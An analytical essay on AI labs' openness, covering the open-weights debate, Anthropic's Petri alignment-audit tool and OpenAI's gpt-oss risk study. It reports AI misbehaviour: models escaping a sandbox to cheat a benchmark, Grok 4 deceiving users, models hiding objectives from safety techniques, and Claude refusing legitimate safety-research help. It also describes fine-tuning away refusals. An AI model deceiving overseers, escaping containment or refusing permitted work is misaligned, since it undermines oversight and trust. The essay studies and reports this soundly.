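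Of these policies, only the testing rule would put a real burden on Anthropic's work on Claude. Export controls on chips mostly hurt Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them, which gives Nvidia, the letter's organiser, its own commercial reason to disagree with Amodei. A crackdown on distillation would hamper Anthropic's competitors and do Anthropic little harm.

#### Do open weights help defenders?

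The two sides agree on several points. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern, though they defend distillation as an ordinary technique. Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control.

The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about who benefits most from a powerful model that anyone can download. The signatories argue that outside researchers can study open models, find their flaws and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

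An incident that same month gave the signatories some support. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, closed OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and used a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's production systems. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused because the material looked like a security risk, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

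One incident can't show that defenders generally gain more than attackers. A closed developer could also solve Hugging Face's problem by giving trusted security teams a version that refuses less, though the victim of an attack may not have time to apply for access.

Amodei's main worry is that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. Nobody can vaccinate a country overnight, the way a software company can send a patch to all its customers. What happens with cyberattacks is therefore limited evidence about biological attacks, and a model that is reasonably safe to release given the risk of cyberattacks could still be much too dangerous given the risk of biological ones.

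A post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, expresses less concern about waiting to restrict open weights. It notes that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. It argues that if AI makes attackers better gradually, a small attack will probably come before a huge one, and governments will then act. But it concedes that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first. Whether to restrict open weights now seems to me to depend mainly on how likely that is, which the historical record can't settle.

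Amodei's position also has a gap. He approves of open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, according to the same post. He says tests should decide, but doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails. If a closed developer could pass by promising to monitor its users, the same test would allow Claude and block an equally capable open model, because an open-weight developer couldn't make that promise. This might be the right result, but it would amount to a ban on open weights at the frontier.

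### The charge of protecting incumbents

David Sacks's complaint that safety rules could entrench the largest companies applies to almost any regulation. Masnick makes a more specific version of it in Techdirt, arguing that if mandatory tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only handicaps cheaper competitors. He also expects mandatory testing to become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

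Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". The testing rule he supports would apply to Claude and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei also has an answer on distillation, though it has little to do with product safety. Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. Masnick's objection counters Amodei's fear of misuse but doesn't address his fear of China catching up. Readers who don't share his fear about China have little reason to support the crackdown.

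Whether testing costs are a serious worry depends on the details. If the tests for one model cost $10 million, they would equal about 0.03% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but a tenth of the revenue of a developer with $100 million. An exemption for weaker models helps the small developer only until its model is good enough to compete with Claude, which is when the protection matters most. Public funding for the tests would remove much of the problem.

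Anthropic has supported rules that would bind it too. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Axios reported that OpenAI later endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic's endorsement is some evidence against the idea that it wants rules only for other companies, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs.

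It is also unclear how much the leading labs would gain from restrictions. Cheap open models could reduce their profit margins, but Axios suggests that restricting those models could too, by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They could therefore keep weights closed for safety reasons even if that cost money, and could also release an old model for the public's benefit.

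The prospectus shows how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on access to its models. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. About 83% of the 2025 revenue came from usage charges. An amended filing added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

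Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep Claude's weights closed. If it released them, any cloud company could run the model and charge slightly more than the cost of the electricity and machines. Anthropic's largest customers could run it themselves. Two customers provided around a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). Anthropic would still have to pay for training the next model, and it has committed about $900 billion to infrastructure.

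#### Theft

Anthropic told investors that its weights are valuable targets for state-sponsored spies, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). A thief who copied them would get the finished model without paying for its training, and Anthropic could not switch the copy off. Theft is in one way worse than a public release, because a hostile government would have the model while researchers and defenders elsewhere would not.

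Anthropic put off pre-training (the first and usually longest stage of training) for a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay is better evidence that Anthropic takes the threat seriously than a statement of principle would be, because a month matters when open models are only a few months behind.

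Either motive could explain the delay. A competitor with stolen weights could sell Claude for less, but a government that secretly used them for surveillance would take few of Anthropic's customers. Precautions against spies therefore look more like a safety or national-security measure than a way to protect sales. But Anthropic also warned investors that failing to keep foreign governments away from its technology could bring regulation, a damaged reputation and lost business, which even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to avoid.

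#### Distillation

Closed weights make copying a model harder but don't prevent it. Without the weights, a competitor can still buy access to Claude, send it a huge number of questions, and train its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Alibaba had carried out the largest such operation against the company so far, according to a report that Techdirt quotes.

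According to Zhou's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that distillation could make Claude less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper products. It could also reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safety controls. The safety concern is plausible because whoever distils a model chooses which answers to train on, so they can collect Claude's solutions to programming problems and leave out its refusals.

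Distillation is a better reason to monitor who buys access than to keep weights closed. Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns of queries and close the accounts behind them. If it released the weights, competitors could query their own copies without limit, but they would have little need to distill a model they already had.

#### Accidents, including other companies'

About 94 pages of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that AI could pose existential risks to humanity and that autonomous models might take harmful actions at scale without anyone's involvement. It also warned that losses from a catastrophic accident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could pay.

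That limit would be a problem for Anthropic even if another lab caused the accident, because insurers that had just paid for one disaster might refuse to cover the next. So Anthropic has a selfish reason to be wary of its rivals' open releases.

### How open models limit prices

An open model can hold down the price of a closed one even if few customers switch, because customers will pay extra for Claude only up to the value of its better results. Patience argued in October that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

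Suppose an open model costs 20 cents per job and gets one job in ten wrong, and each mistake costs the customer $5 to fix. The average job then costs 70 cents. With a closed model that gets one job in fifty wrong, fixing mistakes costs an average of 10 cents per job, so the customer will pay up to 60 cents per job to use it. If a new version of the open model gets one job in twenty wrong, its average cost falls to 45 cents, and the most the closed developer can charge drops to 35 cents, even if the customer has never used the open model.

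Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reported around the time of the letter that companies with high token bills were becoming more interested in open models. New software may also make switching easier. In October, Google launched an agent that chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. If such tools include open models, they could move a customer's work away from Claude without the customer deciding to switch.

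PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives reasons to expect a slower effect. PitchBook estimated in June that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that switching costs last longer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had 54% of the business market for AI coding. Customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software, so an open model with equally good scores would not remove all the work of switching.

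Anthropic's results fit the slower version so far. Its revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters, the period in which Kimi K3 appeared, and Axios found that business customers were still paying premium prices during the summer. But revenue can rise quickly while prices fall, if customers use the product much more. The best evidence of a price limit would be Anthropic cutting its prices soon after a strong open release, on the kinds of work that the open model did well.

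### When a government withdraws access

Amodei counts the ability to withdraw a closed model as a safety advantage. In June 2026, the US government used this ability. The White House had raised a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The Commerce Department then restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all countries, and foreign nationals could no longer use them.

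Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably check everyone's nationality. The models were offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic restored them once the government lifted the restrictions, but it warned investors that similar restrictions could return, and that they could last longer or cover more models.

Nobody could have done this to Kimi K3, because a hospital in Germany that had downloaded it would have kept its copy whatever the US or Chinese government decided. People who fear dangerous models will reasonably see the three-week June episode as evidence that a government can stop a closed model in an emergency. Foreign customers may also reasonably see it as a good reason to use an open one.

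The episode also complicates the suspicion that Anthropic talks about danger to sell its products. About five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics said these warnings had helped bring about the restrictions, which would mean that the warnings at times cost Anthropic a lot of money.

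### Which reasons would remain?

Two imaginary cases help to separate the reasons for keeping Claude's weights. In one, Claude earns nothing. In the other, nobody can misuse it.

| Reason to keep the weights | If Claude earned nothing | If misuse were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay for access | Disappears | Remains |
| Criminals could remove the safeguards | Remains | Disappears |
| A hostile government could use the model | Remains | Disappears |
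| Competitors could study how Anthropic builds models | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Anthropic could not withdraw a model that misbehaves on its own | Remains | Remains |

Only the last reason holds fully in both cases, and its strength depends on how well tests find faults before release. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. If tests miss more faults, the ability to withdraw a model becomes more valuable, and the testing before release that Amodei proposes becomes a less reliable way to show that an open model is safe.

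Retired models are more informative because they come close to both imaginary cases. Anthropic no longer earns money from a model it has stopped selling, and if people can already download something more capable, releasing the old model should add little danger. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier, and Epoch AI estimates about four. A Claude model well over a year old should therefore usually be weaker than the best open ones, although it might still be better at a particular dangerous task.

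Anthropic could still have reasons to withhold the weights besides hiding its training methods. Attackers could experiment on an old Claude in private to find ways around its safeguards that also work on the current one. There may also be a legal reason. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and public weights could make it easier for authors to search a model for passages it had memorised.

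Keeping retired models closed therefore suggests that ordinary misuse isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the real reason is money. Anthropic could make the question easier to answer by testing a retired Claude and the best open models for the same dangerous capabilities and publishing the results. If the old Claude did worse on every test, fear of public misuse would no longer be a good reason to withhold its weights.

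The modular training method that Anthropic developed with AE Studio offers another test. It can't remove dangerous knowledge from models already trained in the usual way, but Anthropic could use it to train a small new Claude and leave out the dangerous modules before releasing the weights. If the method worked well at that size and Anthropic still didn't release the weights, commercial reasons would become a more likely explanation for keeping them closed.

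## Petri: an alignment test given away and then handed to a nonprofit

Anthropic published Petri in October 2025, updated it in January 2026, and in May handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes software for evaluating AI models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Petri automates work that researchers used to do by hand. To find out whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals, a researcher had to invent a company, write its emails, build the software the model would use, run the test and read everything the model produced. With Petri, the researcher writes a paragraph and other AI models do most of the rest.

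### How an audit works

An audit involves three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays the people and software around it, and the judge scores the conversation afterwards. A researcher writes a paragraph, called a seed instruction, that describes the situation to create and the behaviour to look for.

One of Anthropic's scenarios tests whether a model will report its employer's wrongdoing when nobody has asked it to. An audit goes roughly like this:

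1. The seed instruction tells the auditor to place the target in a fictional company as an autonomous agent, with evidence of wrongdoing somewhere in the company's files.
2. The auditor makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts) and makes up tools for it, such as one for opening files and one for sending email.
3. Playing the user, the auditor asks for something dull, like a summary of some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
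4. When the target tries to open a file, the auditor writes the contents on the spot. One file might be a memo about dumping toxic waste.
5. The target may summarise the memo along with everything else, raise it with a manager, or email a regulator. If it tries to send an email, the auditor replies that the email has gone out, although nothing has left the simulation.
6. If the target refuses to play along or seems suspicious, the auditor can wind the conversation back and try another approach.
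7. The judge reads the transcript and scores it.

The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 qualities that the judge can score from 1 to 10, giving a written reason that cites particular messages. A full run covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, usually takes a few hours, and incurs significant model usage fees.

When Anthropic ran the whistleblowing scenario on seven models, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for reporting, at about 0.8 out of 1, and GPT-5 lowest, at about 0.25. The researchers then changed one detail at a time. Reporting fell most when they told the model less about its freedom to act, and it also fell when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that these models were following the pattern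 of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

### Three versions

For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 leading models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5, with both at about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o scored worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Older Claude models scored worse than Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 3 was one of the two most sycophantic models.

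Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional". It said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual situations, that the AI auditors limited how good the tests could be, and that reducing behaviour to a number loses information. It also admitted that its own model Sonnet 4.5, which did best in the evaluation, often speculated about whether it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

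Much of the later work on Petri has gone into that problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, bringing the total to 181, and rewrote many of the old ones to give the auditor less room to invent implausible details. It also added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for rewriting if it looks unrealistic. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test fell by a median of 47%. The developers had no firm evidence about models that notice the test and keep quiet.

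In the more realistic tests, opportunities to misbehave came up later in a conversation and among ordinary material, which made them easier to miss. Some models passed only because they did not detect these opportunities.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well in the January comparison, ahead of the other models. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out for deceiving users. It would do something nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when the user asked.

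Version 3.0, released in May, split the auditor and the target into separate components that users can change independently. It came with an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside the coding product that customers use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, Dish works with Claude Code and with OpenAI's and Google's equivalents. The target gets the product's real system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor still fakes most of the tool results.

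Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, a companion tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues released in December 2025 (*Bloom*). Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour in scenarios that people have written, while Bloom generates its own scenarios to measure how often a single behaviour occurs.

### The handover, and an earlier gift

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri out of any lab's control, so that people across the industry would regard its results as "neutral and credible". Meridian also maintains Inspect, the testing framework on which Anthropic built Petri. Inspect came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

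Meridian Labs now describes Petri as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team, based on Anthropic's original work. By that description, Anthropic is no longer a partner. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement who would pay for the work or choose the default scenarios.

Anthropic compared the handover to its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects. MCP is a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one piece of connecting software, so connecting 10 applications to 50 tools takes 60 pieces instead of up to 500.

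MCP has an obvious commercial use, because Claude is worth more to a company if it can read the company's files and calendar. The connectors complement the model, so Anthropic benefits when other people write them. Tool makers are more likely to write connectors if no single AI company controls the standard. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly calls MCP's new home "at least a partial guarantee of its independence". Giving MCP away also has a drawback for Anthropic, much as Java did for Sun, because customers can use the same connectors with another company's model.

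Neutrality is useful to Petri because people who read a safety score have to trust whoever designed the test. This is different from a connector, which either works or doesn't, regardless of who wrote the standard.

### When a lab writes its own test

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 to push for outside audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage thinks AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework. With Petri, Anthropic was evaluating other companies' models as well as its own.

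Claude came first or joint first in both of Anthropic's Petri comparisons. Claude models also did best overall when Anthropic used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models. These results are good publicity for a company that markets itself on safety. They may also be accurate, since Anthropic puts a lot of effort into the behaviours these tools measure. But a company can write a test that favours its own model without falsifying anything or intending to favour it.

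Changing the mix of scenarios is one way to change how models rank on a test. Suppose one model always flatters users but never lies to them, and another always lies but never flatters. On a test with 80 scenarios about flattery and 20 about lying, the flatterer fails 80 times and the liar 20 times. If the mix is reversed, so is the ranking. Anthropic acknowledged that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, which it called "largely arbitrary".

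Somebody also has to decide which behaviour is bad. Anthropic thinks current models generally shouldn't report wrongdoing on their own initiative, because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it. That seems right to me for now, but someone who wanted AI systems to expose corporate crime might count a transcript of a model doing so as a success.

The judge can be biased too. Anthropic checked Bloom's scores against 40 transcripts its researchers had labelled by hand. Of the 11 judge models it tried, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the researchers, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5. Claude may be the better judge, or it may have learned Anthropic's idea of bad behaviour in training, which would also make it agree with Anthropic's researchers. Labels from people outside the company would help show which explanation is right. Petri 2.0 partly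 addressed the problem by averaging the scores of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and by using auditors from two companies.

None of this helps if a developer trains its model on the test. Petri's scenarios are public, so a developer can train on them deliberately, or by accident when it collects text from the web. The model might then behave well in Petri's fictional companies but no better anywhere else. Bloom offers some protection because it writes new scenarios for each run, although a developer could also use it to generate training material. It also helps if developers disclose what they trained on. OpenAI clarified in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) which of its own alignment tests it had built after training.

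The online reference page *Petri* describes version 2.0 as a smaller, public form of the audit that Anthropic runs internally. When Anthropic planted three models that it had made into saboteurs, the internal version's automated auditor caught only one without help. A person caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Someone who runs Petri and looks only at the average scores could easily miss a dangerous model.

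### Who else uses it

UK AISI had a version of Petri before the public did, and has probably done the most to improve it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found the public version of Petri often unrealistic, because the auditor would invent suspiciously convenient tools or return obviously fake results. So they studied how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers and built an imitation of it on top of Petri. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it picked the original as more test-like 74% of the time.

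Souly and colleagues tested three Claude models and GPT-5 and found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage attempts, but every one that a person checked was a false alarm. They warned that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of getting away with it. They also found that Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when the aim was to make models less autonomous. This result from Anthropic's own tool is awkward for the company, which presents Claude as a help to safety researchers.

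For Petri 2.0, Anthropic adopted the British team's distinction between two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from the task itself, such as giving a model unusual power, and are hard to remove without spoiling the test. Others come from clumsy staging, which better software can fix. Dish, which uses real product prompts and tools, takes much the same approach as the imitation Claude Code.

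Researchers elsewhere have also used Petri. *Audit tools of the trade (2026)* calls it a leading tool for automated evaluation and lists several studies that used it, including an independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds (2026)* used 50 of its public scenarios to look for ways to make audits more realistic. Another group's *A multi-agent extension for Petri* tests several AI agents together.

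#### Rival labs

At least two competitors have used Petri on their own models and published the results. In April 2026, less than three months after Anthropic singled out Grok 4 for deception, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included an audit with an internal tool xAI built from Petri 2.0. xAI wrote its own scenarios and compared the new model only with earlier Groks. Some results were unflattering. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. The audit table has no row for deceiving users. xAI instead reported a separate honesty test, on which the rate of dishonesty fell from 43% to 27%.

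Meta went further in July, when its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave Petri 3.0 results for its own model and three competitors on 173 scenarios, averaged over three auditors. The table shows six of the twelve measures, scored from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better.

| Behaviour | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with misuse | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
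| Deceiving the user | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Making up details of its input | 1.67 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Self-preservation | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| Blackmail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Meta's model beat Claude at resisting misuse, which shows the risk Anthropic took by letting competitors run the test. Meta also published the measures on which its own model came last. Many of the scores are so close to 1 that the test can now hardly separate the best models. The models may have become better behaved, or developers may have learned what such tests measure, and the average scores can't show which.

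For a more detailed audit, Meta changed Anthropic's Petri to put more pressure on the target, used Bloom to write scenarios, and judged the results against its own principles rather than Anthropic's definition of good behaviour. Meta's first principle is that the model must remain open to oversight and correction by Meta.

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published Petri results for their own models, although OpenAI and Anthropic earlier tested each other's models, and Anthropic used a forerunner of Petri to do so. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every lab should run every test that any lab runs, partly so that readers can compare models. Meta's report comes closest to that. Neither Meta nor xAI has said that a Petri result made it delay a model.

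### Which explanations fit

The idea that companies give away complements to their products explains the release of MCP much better than that of Petri. Very few of Claude's customers need an alignment audit before they can use it, although a company about to give a coding agent access to its systems might want to run Dish. Petri also makes it easier to compare Claude with a cheaper model. The idea that Anthropic released Petri to raise rivals' costs fits even less well, because Petri made testing cheaper for xAI and Meta, and nobody has to use it.

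The evidence for selective openness is much stronger. Anthropic released Petri as groundwork, UK AISI found its worst fault and showed how to fix it, and Anthropic built similar improvements into later versions. Recruitment may also have been a motive, since Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, which both train new safety researchers. Anthropic handed long-term maintenance to a nonprofit, but only after two large updates that included a lot of unglamorous work on realism and infrastructure.

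Anthropic's handling of Petri is also consistent with wanting to set a standard, since it released the tool early, made it easy to use and handed it to a neutral nonprofit, Meridian. Anthropic hasn't described its arrangements with Meridian, so it's unclear whether it has kept any say over later versions. So far, its rivals have used the software but replaced the scenarios, which limits how much influence anyone can gain from the defaults.

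If Anthropic feared an accident at another lab, or sincerely cared about safety, it would help its competitors test their models and make the test work on open-weight ones. Petri worked on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, from the start. But Kimi K2 scored among the worst, and Anthropic lost nothing by reporting that, so this is weaker evidence of either motive than releasing a tool that made Kimi K2 safer to use would be. Anthropic also published the whistleblowing result, in which a Claude model was the most likely to act on its own, and that is harder to explain as marketing.

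Anthropic's decision to keep its fuller internal audit private is consistent with either a commercial or a safety motive, because secrecy stops competitors from copying the audit and from training their models to pass it. If Anthropic let Meridian or UK AISI run the private scenarios on every lab's models, including Claude, and publish the scores, it would give up most of the commercial advantage and still keep competitors from training on the test.

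## OpenAI's gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard: open weights below the frontier

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private. The timing meant OpenAI would lose less business to its own free models, because it was about to sell customers something better.

The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion of them for each token, so it can run on a single data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the models. OpenAI also published software for running them, but not their training data.

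The open-weight models that OpenAI has released since then do narrower jobs. gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, labels content according to a policy. Privacy Filter, from April 2026, masks names, account numbers and other personal details in text. OpenAI says it has 1.5 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a user's own machine. There seems to be no general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news site's account of a Hugging Face report, lists the main original American open models above 100 billion parameters from January to July 2026, all of them from Nvidia, Arcee AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

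### Why give a model away?

OpenAI's first public reason for releasing open weights was customer demand. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that start-ups and developers wanted models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). A hospital that can't send patient records to another company's servers would not have paid for GPT-5 for that work, so OpenAI loses no sale by giving it a free model.

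On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) added a political reason, arguing that other countries would build their AI on American technology and that the country with the most widely adopted models would shape the standards that others follow. This applies the standard-setting explanation to nations. Chinese developers were already releasing open models, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) credits those models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, with reviving American interest in open releases.

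OpenAI also wrote that open models "complement our hosted models". This is sometimes true, since gpt-oss works with the same programming interface as OpenAI's paid models, and OpenAI's launch post directs customers who need more than text to the paid ones. But gpt-oss can also replace a paid model. A company that was sorting routine emails with o4-mini, a paid model of about the same ability, could download gpt-oss and stop paying OpenAI.

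A less public-spirited reason appears in an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to the board in October 2022. The email came out in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduces part of it. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware, before Stability or anyone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Investors are unlikely to pay to develop something that people can already get free.

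OpenAI didn't release that model, and by August 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba had already released strong open models, so gpt-oss could no longer deter them from doing so. The email is therefore weak evidence about gpt-oss, but it does show that OpenAI's chief executive had thought of an open release as a way to hurt competitors. Neither of the company's August 2025 posts mentions this idea.

*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI signed the open-weights letter within days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI accepts open models as long as closed ones stay ahead.

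### Training the model to do harm

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm someone could do with it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss as an attacker would and measured how capable it became, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

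The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology relevant to weapons, using a web browser, and another to do well on hacking exercises. They didn't test the third danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, a model's ability to improve AI, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

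The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the framework's High level, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. If gpt-oss couldn't beat o3 even after hostile training, it was probably below High as well. The comparison with the open models was meant to measure how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

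Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

In biology, the hostile version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable open model. But when gpt-oss had no browser or hostile training, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched it on most of OpenAI's tests. Even the hostile version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

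The hacking results were less worrying. Extra training barely helped, and o3 matched or beat gpt-oss on every test. Neither model completed any exercise that simulated an attack on a whole network without hints from the researchers. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools, or dropping promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security.

The study also reports a disappointing result for filtering training data, a popular safeguard. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on those datasets in full.

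#### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training dataset was fairly small and their software tools were simple. An attacker might also gain more by putting back the knowledge that had been filtered out. Some of the scores had margins of error several points wide.

The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. Those models got no hostile training, so the study understates what an attacker could do with them and overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. This bias makes the study's finding that the advance was small more convincing.

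I would put less weight on the comparison with o3, because the gap between an acceptable model and an unacceptable one was narrow. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations, but the company still made the final decision about its own model.

### No worse than what people already have

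Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss depends on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Suppose 100 people want to misuse AI and an existing free model would let 10 of them succeed. Another model of the same strength would still let 10 succeed, so its marginal risk is zero. If a stronger model let 15 succeed, its marginal risk would be the five additional people who succeed.

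By this argument, releasing the weights of a model behind the frontier is usually acceptable, because people who want to do harm can already run something comparable on their own machines. They have no such equivalent to a frontier model. Publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical level for cybersecurity, would give attackers all the capabilities that Astra has and existing open models lack, and no one could enforce its safeguards.

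The comparison with o3 helps to show that gpt-oss wasn't very dangerous in absolute terms. But only the comparison with other open models can show that releasing it added little danger, because people who use o3 through OpenAI's service have to get past its refusals and may lose their accounts.

The rule has a serious weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level. Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a scale of danger where 100 means catastrophe, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. The seventh release would score 101 without any developer having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too.

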